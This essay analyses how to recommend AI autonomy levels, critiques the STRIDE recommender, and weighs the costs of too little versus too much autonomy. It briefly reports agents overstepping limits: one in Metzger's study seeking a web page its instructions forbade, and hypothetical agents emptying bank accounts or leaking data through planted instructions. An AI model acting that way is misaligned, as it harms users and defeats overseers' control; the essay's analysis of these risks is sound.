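# Recommending too little or too much AI autonomy: how to weigh the two mistakes

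## What it means to recommend a level of autonomy

Anyone who uses an AI model for a task has to decide how much of the work the model does by itself. A person can ask it one question and read the answer, have it help with a series of steps, or give it a goal and leave it to plan, use software tools and act. A *recommender* is a system or procedure that advises on this choice. It may be a paper checklist, or a program such as the one Asthana, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *STRIDE*, which takes a task description and returns a level of autonomy. A recommender can advise giving the AI too little freedom to do the job, or more than the job needs or safely allows.

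### One outage, handled two ways

Both errors are easy to see in the search for the cause of a live outage. On 18 November 2025, traffic began to fail across the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. Cloudflare's bot-detection software reads a list of features from a file that spreads automatically to all the company's machines. Cloudflare (2025) later explained that the file had doubled in size that day, exceeded a limit in the software and made it crash. Staff at first suspected an attack by a flood of hostile traffic. According to Computer Weekly, they were misled because the company's status page, which runs outside its own network, happened to go down at the same time, and because the network seemed to recover for short spells. The fault itself produced those recoveries, since machines fetched a fresh file every five minutes and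 some got a good one. According to ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025* (2025), the same test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

Suppose a fixed script, written in advance by engineers who knew the usual failures, had searched for the cause. It tests a connection, compares traffic with the known signs of an attack, checks the latest software release and prints a result. If it runs at 11:35, the connection test passes and the script may well stop there. If it runs at 11:40, it moves on to the attack check because its writers put that next. The most useful clue is that the failures come and go at five-minute intervals, but the script can't use that clue unless somebody foresaw it.

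The search could instead go to an agent, a model that picks its own next step from what it has just found. An agent can notice the five-minute pattern, look for whatever refreshes at that interval and find the file. It can also fail in a way the script cannot. If it is allowed to change the network's settings as well as read them, and it assumes an attack in the first minutes as the staff did, it could start blocking legitimate visitors before anyone has looked. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) provides some evidence for this worry. It tested eleven language models on 754 recorded cloud faults. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, named the right cause without having collected the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one test application and 29.4% on the other. A lucky guess does no harm in a written diagnosis, but an agent that can change the network might act on a wrong guess.

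### Three levels and five roles

The arrangements between a script and an agent that acts freely can be sorted into three levels. A *model call* is one response without memory. An *assistant* works through guided steps under a person. An *agent* plans for itself and uses tools with little supervision. The same task can be done at different levels. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of root-cause analysis in cloud systems, compares an agent with a model that answers in a single pass. The agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, while the single-pass model receives all the alerts and system knowledge at once and answers without tools.

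Fixed scripts also need a place among the levels of autonomy, since many now contain models. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) distinguish workflows from agentic systems by control flow, the order of the steps. Designers fix the order of a workflow beforehand and the model fills in some of the steps, whereas the model in an agentic system directs the order as it goes. Most of the enterprise deployments they observed were workflows. A script with ten model calls is therefore still at the level of the model call, because none of the calls determines which step comes next.

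*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale that roughly lines up with the previous one. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and it names each level after the user's remaining role. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any point. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* steps in only when the agent hits a blocker or wants sign-off on a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

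| Level | Who chooses the next step | In the outage | Nearest user roles in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | A person or a script | An engineer pastes in the alerts and reads one diagnosis | Operator |
| Assistant | A person, with suggestions from the model | The model proposes checks, runs those the engineer picks and summarises the results | Operator, collaborator |
| Agent | The model | The model investigates on its own and reports, or acts | Approver, observer |

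The consultant level falls between agent and assistant because the AI does the planning, as an agent would, but keeps asking for direction, as an assistant would.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. In their example, the same model, with the same tools on the same computer, gets the same request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-scoped job. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes benchmark scores, which measure how well an agent performs, from evaluations of autonomy, which have to measure how much user involvement it requests. A better model is not, by itself, a reason to recommend a higher level of autonomy.

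### Dynamism

Many accounts treat a task's *dynamism* as a reason to recommend a particular level of autonomy. Dynamism is how much the right next step depends on events or findings that appear only during the work. The Cloudflare search had a lot of it, whereas copying a known-good file onto a list of machines has almost none.

The notion of task complexity goes back to research on human work. In *Task complexity* (1986), Wood broke tasks down into products, the acts required to make them and the information cues those acts draw on, and derived three dimensions of complexity. Component complexity is the number of acts and cues, and coordinative complexity is how they depend on one another. Dynamic complexity, as restated in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), arises when the world changes during a task in ways that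 affect it, so whoever is doing the task has to monitor and adapt.

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for classifying AI systems along eight dimensions, includes a scale for a closely related property, environmental dynamism. The scale combines the frequency, speed and magnitude of change in the surroundings a system can detect, counting only changes that could affect the system's function. Level 0 means negligible change during operation. At level 3 all three quantities are medium, and at level 5 at least two are high.

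Dynamism as defined here overlaps with the INSYTE scale but does not match it. Exchange rates change every second, but the next step in looking one up is always the same, so the task is not dynamic even though its surroundings are. A task can also be dynamic when its surroundings don't change. Lyu's benchmark stores each fault as a fixed snapshot, so nothing in the simulated system changes while a model investigates, but the right next query still depends on what the last one returned. A recommender that looks only at the surroundings will miss that such a task is dynamic.

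Dynamism is also easy to confuse with difficulty. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, treat difficulty as a person's experience of a task's complexity, which prior knowledge can lower without changing the task. An engineer who has dealt with an oversized configuration file before may find the outage easy, but the outage is just as dynamic. Hard tasks can also be entirely static. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard for three increasingly complex tasks, raising the number of cues and acts while holding dynamic complexity constant. The chatbot reduced mental workload overall and sped up the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as complexity grew. The value of one form of AI help over another therefore changed without any change in dynamism.

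Risk is also separate, because it concerns what happens if the work goes wrong. A script that deletes old customer records can do serious damage even though it follows the same steps every night, while a search through published papers may change course constantly and still put nobody at risk. Irons and colleagues score high stakes and dynamic complexity separately in their rubric for choosing how people and AI should share a task, and give high stakes three times the weight.

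Random variation in a model's output differs from all of these. A model asked twice for a greeting may produce two different ones, but nothing has happened between the requests that changes what anyone should do next. Giving the model more autonomy does not fix this variation, but asking for less randomness does.

### Adaptivity and authority

Autonomy covers two freedoms that a designer can grant separately. *Adaptivity* is the freedom to change the plan and choose the next step. *Authority* is permission to take actions with real effects without asking first. An agent investigating the outage might have full adaptivity, following the evidence from traffic graphs to crash logs to file sizes, but only read-only access throughout. When it finds the oversized file, it reports it, and an engineer restores the old version.

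Several authors make a similar distinction, but their terms conflict. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority, which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, how independently it makes them. Feng and colleagues contrast autonomy with *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has high autonomy and low agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses autonomy and agency as two axes. Its agency scale runs from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access, to changes that are easy to undo and finally to changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. One of its examples, the "Autonomous Monitor", continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It cannot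 alter official records, and Safin and Balta judge it viable even under strict compliance rules.

Safin and Balta use "agency" to mean an agent's reach. Authority also requires freedom from prior approval, so an agent that can restart a server but must wait for a signature has agency but not authority. Requiring a signature doesn't make a bad action easier to undo, however, and Safin and Balta insist that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. In the outage, an engineer can swap one version of a file for another and swap it back, but nobody can undo wrongly turning away a visitor at 11:40, regardless of who approved the block.

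### The two mistakes

Ali and colleagues set the target for a design at the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome. Call this the floor. A task also has a ceiling, the most autonomy at which the work still comes out well and safely. Feng and colleagues propose a test that approaches the ceiling from above: run the agent with no user involvement, and if it falls short of a set success rate, add involvement one level at a time until it gets there. (This finds a ceiling on performance. Damage done along the way would need a measure of its own.)

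*Under-recommendation* is advising less autonomy than the task needs (the floor), as with the fixed script in the outage. *Over-recommendation* is advising more than the task needs. The extra autonomy mostly wastes money and adds exposure to risk up to the ceiling, which is the most autonomy the task can safely bear, and is dangerous beyond it.

The least autonomy a task needs (the floor) can exceed the most that is acceptable (the ceiling). For example, finding the Cloudflare fault may require an agent, but letting that agent reconfigure the network may be more autonomy than anyone should accept. A recommender that can only choose among three levels of autonomy then has no right answer. One that sets adaptivity and authority separately can recommend an agent that may inspect any part of the network but not change anything.

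### Why misjudging the task is not the same as giving too little autonomy

Underestimating a task's dynamism is an error about the task, and it does not always lead to under-recommendation, which is an error in the advice. With everything else about the task held fixed, an underestimate lowers the recommended level of autonomy only under two conditions. The recommender's rule must assign higher levels to more dynamic tasks, and the error must be large enough to move the estimate across a boundary between levels. Under-recommendation can also occur when the estimate is perfect, for instance if the boundaries are in the wrong place.

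Asthana and colleagues recommend more autonomy as dynamism grows, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells developers to start with workflows and move to agents only when a task needs dynamic routing or open-ended exploration. The rubric from Irons and colleagues does the opposite. Low dynamic complexity scores 0 points and counts towards automation, in which the AI completes the whole task, including the decision, while medium or high dynamic complexity scores 2 points and counts towards keeping a human involved. Under this rubric, mistaking a changeable task for a stable one shifts the advice towards more autonomy. The shift is small. Across nine scientific tasks, the only one rated fit for automation scored 16 and the next lowest scored 24, so 2 points would not have closed the gap.

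The two rules point in opposite directions, and part of the reason may be the age of the evidence. Irons and colleagues rely on evidence that automated systems are brittle in dynamic settings, some of it from 2009, long before there were agents that could replan. But the larger reason seems to be that the rules concern different freedoms. Asthana and colleagues are mainly asking whether the system must be able to change its plan, which is adaptivity. Irons and colleagues are asking whether a human should keep control of the decision, which is closer to authority. A changeable task can easily call for a system with more adaptivity and less authority.

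A recommendation can also lead to harm through what people infer from the level. Porter and colleagues warn that people may classify a system as low in autonomy, assume it is low in risk, and overlook a fast-changing environment that makes it harder for the operator to keep things safe. Suppose a recommender wrongly judges the outage stable and advises a script. Because the level is low, nobody watches the script run, and someone will only read the result at the end. At 11:35 the script reports that all is well. That one wrong estimate has given the task both too little autonomy and too little supervision.

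### The claim under test

The claim that underestimating how much a task will change is a riskier error than overestimating it has two readings. Let *L*ᵤ and *L*ₒ be the average losses from an underestimate and an overestimate, and let *p*ᵤ and *p*ₒ be how often each occurs. On the first reading, an underestimate does more damage when it happens (*L*ᵤ > *L*ₒ). On the second, underestimates do more damage in total (*p*ᵤ*L*ᵤ > *p*ₒ*L*ₒ). If an underestimate causes three times the loss of an overestimate but happens a fifth as often, the claim is true on the first reading and false on the second.

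The losses from misjudging how much a task changes depend on the rule for recommending autonomy. If the rule gives more autonomy to more changeable tasks, the claim that underestimates are worse holds only if rigid help on a changing task does more damage than needless freedom on a stable one. For example, the hours lost to a script stuck on the wrong branch would have to outweigh the expense of an idle agent and the harm it might do with whatever authority it holds. Under a rule like that of Irons and colleagues, which gives more changeable tasks less autonomy, the claim holds only if unsupervised AI decisions on a changing task are worse than the loss of human time spent watching a stable one. Under either rule, neglected supervision can add to the losses from underestimates. A finding that agents trace outages that scripts cannot would therefore support the claim for a recommender built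 like STRIDE, but would not affect it for one built like the rubric.

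## Scoring how much a task will change while it is being done

A recommender has to estimate a task's dynamism before the work begins, usually from only a written description. Asthana and colleagues at IBM Research do this in STRIDE with explicit formulas, and they report that its errors came mainly from rating dynamism too low. Their study offers less evidence than its headline figures suggest on whether underestimating dynamism is the more serious mistake.

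### From a description to a level

STRIDE first has a language model split the task into subtasks by picking out action verbs such as "search" and nouns such as "flights". A request to plan a five-day trip becomes searching for flights, finding hotels, planning a budget and researching activities. STRIDE then links the subtasks in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram with no loops whose arrows show which subtask must precede or feed another. This slightly favours steady tasks. An engineer tracing an outage often returns to an earlier check because a later finding has changed what its result means, and a graph without loops cannot represent that return. The graph also omits subtasks that only a later finding would reveal.

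Each subtask *s* then gets an Agentic Suitability Score, which is a weighted sum of four ratings:

ASS(*s*) = *w*ᵣ·R(*s*) + *w*ₜ·T(*s*) + *w*ₛ·S(*s*) + *w*ᵨ·ρ(*s*)

R is the depth of reasoning, from 0 for a simple lookup to 2 for multi-step analysis. T is the need for tools (0 for none, 1 for one, 2 for several), and S is the need for memory (0 for none, 1 within a session, 2 across sessions). The last rating, ρ, is risk, which covers compliance violations, computing overhead and endless loops.

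Dynamism has a formula of its own, the True Dynamism Score:

TDS(*s*) = α·W(*s*) + β·V(*s*) − γ·M(*s*)

W is workflow variability, or how much branches in the work and changes in its surroundings alter the best path. V is tool volatility, such as when an outside service changes the format of its replies or goes down. M is model instability, the variation in a model's output caused by vague prompts or chance. Subtracting M should keep random variation in wording from being counted as real change in the task.

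A third formula determines whether the system should stop to check and revise its own work on a subtask:

SR(*s*) = 1 if TDS(*s*) ≥ θ and at least one of C(*s*), N(*s*) and V(*s*) holds; otherwise 0

C means that the subtask has conditional branches, N means that it uses tools with unpredictable output, and V now means that somebody has to validate results midway. A result of 1 adds routines for error recovery and replanning.

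Finally, STRIDE pools the scores of the subtasks into a profile of the whole task. A classifier compares this profile with a store of past tasks and returns the likeliest of the three levels, not the level with the lowest expected cost. Asthana and colleagues print the scores of five tasks:

| Task | Reasoning | Tools | Memory | Dynamism | Risk | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an exchange rate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | Low | Model call |
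| Summarise a meeting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | Medium | Assistant |
| Plan a five-day trip | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.78 | High | Agent |
| Check documents for legal compliance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | High | Agent |
| Find the cause of a Kubernetes incident | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | High | Agent |

(Kubernetes is software that runs applications across many machines. The incident task consists of matching recent changes against live alerts.)

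The order is sensible, but these five tasks don't show that the dynamism score adds anything. All the ratings rise together, and the three agent tasks have identical ratings for reasoning, tools, memory and risk. A rule that ignored dynamism and recommended an agent whenever reasoning and tools both scored 2 would pick the same three. The cases where dynamism ought to matter lie between 0.35 and 0.78, and the table has no tasks in that range.

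### What the formulas leave open

Nobody outside the team could recompute the 0.85, because Asthana and colleagues don't publish values for α, β, γ or θ, explain how to measure W, V and M, or specify the classifier. They give sample weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the suitability score, but each is for a different kind of work. For example, 0.4 is the weight on reasoning for planning a trip, and 0.1 is the weight on risk for compliance tasks. They tune the weights on labelled past tasks and later adjust them using deployment results and expert feedback, so there may be no single set to publish.

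They also don't explain how they combine the subtask scores, which could matter a good deal. Suppose a job has ten subtasks, nine of them routine with a dynamism of 0.10 and one a real investigation at 0.85. The average is 0.175, which suggests a model call or perhaps an assistant, while the maximum of 0.85 suggests an agent. A recommender that averages will tend to underestimate how much a task will change when the changes are concentrated in one subtask.

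Asthana and colleagues describe the weight on risk as penalising risky operations, but their formula adds the risk term and the sample weight is positive, so higher risk raises the score. With their four sample weights, the Kubernetes task scores 1.8 before risk is added. If risk runs from 0 to 2 like the other ratings (they give no scale), high risk lifts the total to 2.0. An agent that can delete logs would then look more suitable for autonomy than an otherwise identical one that can only read them. This could be a misprint. The riskiest of the five published tasks did get agents, but that doesn't settle the question, because the team also regards high risk as a normal feature of agents.

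The signs of two terms in the dynamism score raise similar doubts. The score adds tool volatility, though Asthana and colleagues write that volatile tools usually call for retries and better error handling, not for an agent. Subtracting model instability can do more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all three weights are 0.5 and a task has a workflow variability of 0.9 and a tool volatility of 0.5. With a perfectly stable model, the task scores 0.70. With a model instability of 0.8, it scores 0.30, which is lower than the score for summarising a meeting. Yet the task is no steadier than before, and an unstable model gives little reason to expect fewer surprises.

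A low score can also prevent replanning. Under the self-reflection rule, conditional branches and unpredictable tools trigger replanning only if the dynamism score has reached θ. A subtask that scores just below θ therefore gets no replanning routine, even if its branches are obvious, although replanning might have made up for the low estimate.

### The test on 30 tasks

Asthana and colleagues tested STRIDE on 30 tasks in site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), legal compliance, enterprise automation and customer support. They compared it with a baseline that always uses an agent and with the simple rule about reasoning and tools. They also removed STRIDE's components one at a time.

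| Version | Accuracy (%) | Cut in unnecessary agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always an agent | 33.3 | 0 |
| Simple rule | 68.0 | 27.5 |
| Full STRIDE | 92.0 | 45.3 |
| Without splitting into subtasks | 83.0 | 35.2 |
| Without the dynamism score | 80.0 | 33.0 |
| Without weights in the dynamism score | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Without self-reflection | 76.0 | 29.5 |
| Without expert feedback | 85.7 | 37.1 |

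Taken at face value, the dynamism score adds 12 points, or three to four tasks. Removing self-reflection lowers the result by 16 points. This is puzzling because the self-reflection rule needs the dynamism score as an input, so removing the score should also disable or at least change the rule. Asthana and colleagues don't explain how they ran the rule without the score.

The percentages don't fit the number of tasks either. With one verdict per task, 27 correct answers out of 30 would be 90% and 28 would be 93.3%, so accuracy couldn't be 92%. The figures for the four areas, allowing for rounding, would need at least 53 tasks: 19 for the 95% in site reliability, 11 for the 91% in compliance, 9 for the 89% in automation and 14 for the 93% in customer support. The team may have averaged over repeated runs or several judges, but they mention neither. The overall 92% is also the unweighted average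 of the four area figures.

An answer counts as correct here if experts preferred it. Three specialists in Kubernetes incidents worked with the team from March to August 2025, and two specialists in legal verification worked with it in May and June. They fully agreed with STRIDE in 78% of cases, partly agreed in 15% and disagreed in 7%. These experts had also commented on how STRIDE splits tasks and scores dynamism, and the team had adjusted STRIDE's weights in response, so some of the agreement must come from fitting STRIDE to the people who judged it. The team also did not run the tasks at the different levels to find out which one worked.

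Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built the *RouteBench* test in *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* by giving the same questions to a single model and to an agent. Whichever system answered correctly counted as the right choice, or the faster one if both did, or the agent if neither did. Language models then had to make that choice for each question, with a maximum score of 1. Three models scored between 0.41 and 0.57 when given the question and a general profile of the two systems. They scored between 0.65 and 0.75 when they could also consult records of trial runs on similar questions and follow a set of criteria.

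Part of that gain came from familiarity, since two of the three question sets repeated or paraphrased the trial questions. On new questions, GPT-5 rose from 0.26 to 0.61, Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.58 to 0.54. All three are older models, and short questions with known answers are very different from outages. Still, the results suggest that predicting from a description which level will work is much harder than a 92% match with expert opinion implies.

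### What two or three errors can show

Asthana and colleagues write that STRIDE's errors arose mainly in borderline cases, such as summarising several documents, where it underestimated dynamism. It sometimes advised an assistant where experts wanted an agent, "but never the reverse". They count this as a merit because they think it avoids costly over-engineering. They therefore don't claim that underestimating is the riskier error, and if anything they hold the opposite view. The gains they measure, fewer unnecessary agents and 37% lower use of computing resources, fit that view. They don't measure the harm from giving an AI too little freedom, such as a longer outage or an unnoticed breach of the law, though they report experts' remark that assistants often miss unusual cases in regulatory work.

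The pattern is doubtful, because 92% accuracy on 30 tasks means only two or three errors. If STRIDE were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate when it erred, all its errors would be underestimates a quarter of the time if there were two, and an eighth of the time if there were three.

STRIDE's record of no over-recommendations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about twenty tasks could have produced one. The baseline that always uses an agent was right on a third of the tasks, so ten tasks needed an agent and about twenty did not. If STRIDE recommends an agent for a fraction *p* of the tasks that don't need one, the chance of seeing no such mistakes in twenty tasks is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.14, so the result is compatible with STRIDE over-recommending on one in seven of these tasks.

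STRIDE's two or three errors look worse if they were all agent tasks that it gave to an assistant, because it then missed 20% to 30% of the ten tasks that needed an agent. The overall accuracy of 92% doesn't show this, because most of the tasks didn't need one.

"Never the reverse" is also hard to reconcile with the reported 45.3% cut in unnecessary agents. A recommender that never advised an unnecessary agent would have eliminated all twenty, a cut of 100%. A 45.3% cut leaves about eleven, and eleven wrong answers would limit accuracy to 63% at best. Asthana and colleagues don't define the figure, so it may measure something else, such as the amount of work that goes to agents. Their example of partial agreement, "suggesting an assistant instead of an agent for borderline tasks", also seems to contradict the claim. If the experts made that suggestion, which is the natural reading, STRIDE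 had advised an agent where they preferred an assistant.

So the study gives a weak hint that this particular scorer leans towards underestimating. It says nothing about which mistake does more damage.

### A formula that works the other way

Underestimating a task doesn't always lead to too little autonomy, as the rubric from Irons and colleagues showed. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, provide a case where the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Security operations centres are the teams that watch an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. For each of their tasks, Mohsin and colleagues set the AI's autonomy *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

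*A* = 1 − (λ₁·*C* + λ₂·*R*)(1 − *T*)

where *C* is the task's complexity, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1. Complexity and risk lower autonomy, and trust softens the reduction. Trust in turn is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

Let both weights be 0.5 and trust be 0.5. A task whose complexity and risk are both 0.9 gets

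*A* = 1 − (0.45 + 0.45)(0.5) = 0.55.

On the scale that Mohsin and colleagues use, this is the level at which the AI proposes a response and waits for approval before critical actions. Now suppose that somebody scores the same task at 0.3 on both counts:

*A* = 1 − (0.15 + 0.15)(0.5) = 0.85.

That is above the range in which the AI acts by itself and involves analysts only in exceptional cases. Underestimating the task has given the AI too much autonomy. Scoring the complexity wrong but the risk correctly has half the effect, though an autonomy of 0.70 still removes the routine wait for approval.

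Complexity is not quite the same as dynamism, but Mohsin and colleagues clearly have changeable work in mind when they reserve low autonomy for novel and ambiguous tasks. They give an autonomy of 0.1 to 0.3 to investigating a zero-day exploit, an attack through a flaw that the defenders didn't know existed, and 0.8 to 1.0 to blocking an internet address already known to be malicious. STRIDE would very probably send the zero-day investigation to an agent because, much like the Kubernetes task, it needs deep reasoning and several tools, and its course depends on what turns up.

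Neither formula is a strong basis for settling the disagreement. Mohsin and colleagues propose theirs on general grounds, without fitting the weights to outcomes, and it gives poor results at extreme values. It assigns full autonomy whenever trust is full, however complex and risky the task is, and it gives an autonomy of −1 when trust is zero, complexity and risk are at their maximum, and both weights are 1. A single number also has to cover both adaptivity and authority, though investigating a zero-day exploit may require very different amounts of each.

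### Why tasks look steadier on paper

There is some reason to expect any rule to underestimate dynamism when it starts from a written description, because people write procedures for readers who can fill in the gaps. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expenses rule with a $250 threshold. The rule doesn't settle whether an expense of exactly $250 counts, or who approves it when the manager is away, but an experienced clerk knows the answers or knows whom to ask.

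Nakayama and colleagues measured how much of this was missing when they turned such procedures into instructions for agents. One was a 32-line hiring procedure, adapted from an example on the jobs website Indeed, that went through technical tests and interviews to an offer letter. It grew to 110 lines after a model looked for gaps and a developer filled them, adding rules for candidates who withdraw, interviews that need rescheduling and interviewers who disagree. With all the technical detail, it came to about 498 lines. An expenses procedure grew in the same way, from 21 lines to 72 and then to about 446.

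The larger figures exaggerate how much the original description leaves out about changes during the task, because they include lines such as server addresses and settings, which add no decisions. The growth from 32 to 110 lines is a better guide, although it also includes definitions, such as what counts as a business day. A developer and a model wrote these additions by thinking about what might happen, not by watching anyone hire. Even so, a recommender given only the original 32 lines would mistake hiring for a fixed sequence of steps.

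The people who write instructions for incidents also can't foresee every failure, so they include only the branches they know about. *StepFly*, a 2025 work on automating troubleshooting guides, describes a guide that jumps ahead if there has been no recent deployment or relevant code change. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) looked for missing branches by following a software team at Amazon Web Services through 232 incidents over 17 weeks. In the second half of the study, an agent compared its first assessment of each incident with what the operators had done to resolve it, and suggested changes to the runbook, the team's written instructions. The runbook had already grown from 61,392 words to 75,662 in the first eight weeks, before that comparison began.

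Some of that growth would have happened anyway as the software changed. D'Antonio and Xie also assume that any difference between the agent's assessment and the operators' actions is due to a gap in the runbook, when it might just as well be due to a poor assessment. Research at Microsoft also supports the view that such guides have gaps. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that missing information was the most common complaint about the company's troubleshooting guides, at 32.24%, ahead of broken links and wrong instructions. An earlier study there, *AutoTSG* (2022), drew on more than 400 pieces of feedback from developers and found guides that were incomplete, incorrect or out of date.

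Writing guides from records of past incidents doesn't easily solve this problem. Unnikrishnan and colleagues built a system that writes guides this way, copying only commands that engineers had typed. They asked 26 engineers to rate the results, and 61.5% gave good marks for clarity but only 23.1% for completeness. Past incidents can only include exceptions that have already happened, and new ones arise as services change.

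Research on health care compares written procedures with actual work more directly. In *Protocols versus practice*, Elgebli, Hall and Phipps (2024) combined eight sets of procedures for checking prescriptions in English community pharmacies into one model with 28 detailed checks. They then asked twelve pharmacists to think aloud while checking three simulated prescriptions. The pharmacists often left checks out. In a discussion group, more experienced colleagues explained that pharmacists scan the prescription first and choose the remaining checks based on what they see. One of them recognised a particular pair of drugs as a sign of pregnancy, which changes what is worth checking. The work is therefore an investigation in which each step depends on the last, and adding exceptions to the written list of checks wouldn't capture that dependence.

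The same group suggested another reason why procedures diverge from practice. Some checks are marked "check if available", and the pharmacists took these checks to describe a best case and to protect the company if something went wrong. Information on a patient's kidneys or liver is usually unavailable. *When procedures meet practice in community pharmacies* likewise contrasts the work that formal procedures assume with everyday practice, where demands vary and staff and materials may run short.

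*Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Lyons and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which observers compared 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts with the prescriptions and local policies. They found at least one departure from procedure or documentation rules in 47.9% of infusions, but this is not the share of infusions that involved a surprise. Rates ranged from 9.9% to 100% across trusts, and much of that variation comes from how much paperwork a policy demands and whether staff know about it. At the trust with the 100% rate, policy required staff to mark every line with the date and time of connection, and nobody did. Eight other trusts had no such trust-wide rule.

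The reasons staff gave are more informative than the rate. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, nurses described giving fluids before anyone had prescribed them because no doctor was available, and pausing an infusion so that a patient could leave the ward for a scan without an escort. Some corrected prescriptions they could see were wrong. One nurse mistook an unusual but correct prescription for an error. In each case, the next step depended on something that came up during the work and that the procedure didn't cover.

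All this makes it likely that recommenders underestimate how much a task will change, but it doesn't prove that they do. None of these studies scored the same task from both its description and a record of the work, which would show the size and direction of the error. STRIDE's example tasks are single sentences, not procedures, and a model may fill in exceptions that the sentence leaves out. Descriptions can also make a task seem more changeable than it is. A procedure full of "check if available" clauses seems to branch constantly, although staff may always take the same branch in practice. A request that mentions an "ongoing incident" may sound more changeable than the routine restart that resolves it.

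A low estimate does less damage if someone can revise it. STRIDE makes its choice once, at the design stage. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, cites guidance to start with a single model call and test whether it is good enough, replacing some of the prediction with a trial. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, go further and make the first estimate deliberately optimistic. Their agent guesses how much of a software project it needs to look at, does the minimum, and widens its search only if a check on the result fails. On 121 simulated edits, it succeeded every time, matching the best of the more cautious methods at 85% lower cost.

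Under such a scheme, an underestimate results in one failed attempt. But the simulation had a reliable check for every edit and assumed the agent could make each one. The script in the Cloudflare outage also had a check, and the connection test passed at 11:35.

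## What each mistake costs, and which is worse

Asthana and colleagues measured only the cost of using agents where they weren't needed. Too little autonomy also does harm, and much of that harm isn't included in computing costs.

### What too little autonomy costs

A fixed script handles the cases its writers foresaw. When it is given an unusual fault or a contract with an odd clause, it either stops or lets the case through unexamined. If it stops, the task waits until somebody is free to take over. In an outage, that wait can cause most of the damage because the service stays down.

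Too little autonomy also wastes human labour, and this loss is steadier. An assistant that needs direction at every step takes up time a person could spend on something else, and a script needs repair when its surroundings change. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* that programs which click through websites in a fixed order need frequent reworking because page layouts change.

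A rigid tool does more harm if it fails and nobody notices. Schulz and colleagues built a rigid program to download mammogram and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website. Its code favoured the largest frame (a page displayed inside another page), which did not always contain the report. The team had to read the program's logs to find out why it was collecting the wrong documents.

A single model call can also drop text without warning. Metzger (2026), in *When Do Agents Help?*, had a model divide English translations of classical texts so that each passage matched a segment of the original. Single calls returned faulty output for 15 of 452 texts, and one of them omitted a twelve-word phrase from a list of similar clauses. An agent built on the same model returned no faulty output, because in 445 of the 452 sessions it wrote code to split the text instead of retyping it.

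### What too much autonomy costs

The most serious losses come from an agent's actions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with access to a bank account, which can make purchases for its user but can also empty the account. An agent that works through the same screens as a person may delete files or use a stored credit card without setting off a warning.

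An agent that can read someone's messages and post to social media can also leak private information, either by mistake or because an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads. Agents sometimes look for information that their instructions put off limits. In Metzger's study, an agent reviewing another agent's work tried to guess the address of a web page that already matched the text line by line, even though its instructions forbade this. The page didn't exist, so the attempt failed.

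Computing usually costs cents per task, but the bill can grow out of control. *Not All Problems Are Nails, Not All Tools Should Be Hammers* (Rytilahti, Puhtila and colleagues, 2026) warns that software made with AI tools by people without technical training may keep taking up cloud resources without limit because nobody built in an automatic cut-off.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's 1976 work on companies to AI. In that work, whoever delegates a job pays for monitoring, and also bears a "residual loss" when the delegate's decisions differ from the ones they would have made themselves. Giving an AI wider permission to act lowers the monitoring cost, because people review less, but raises the residual loss, because more can go wrong.

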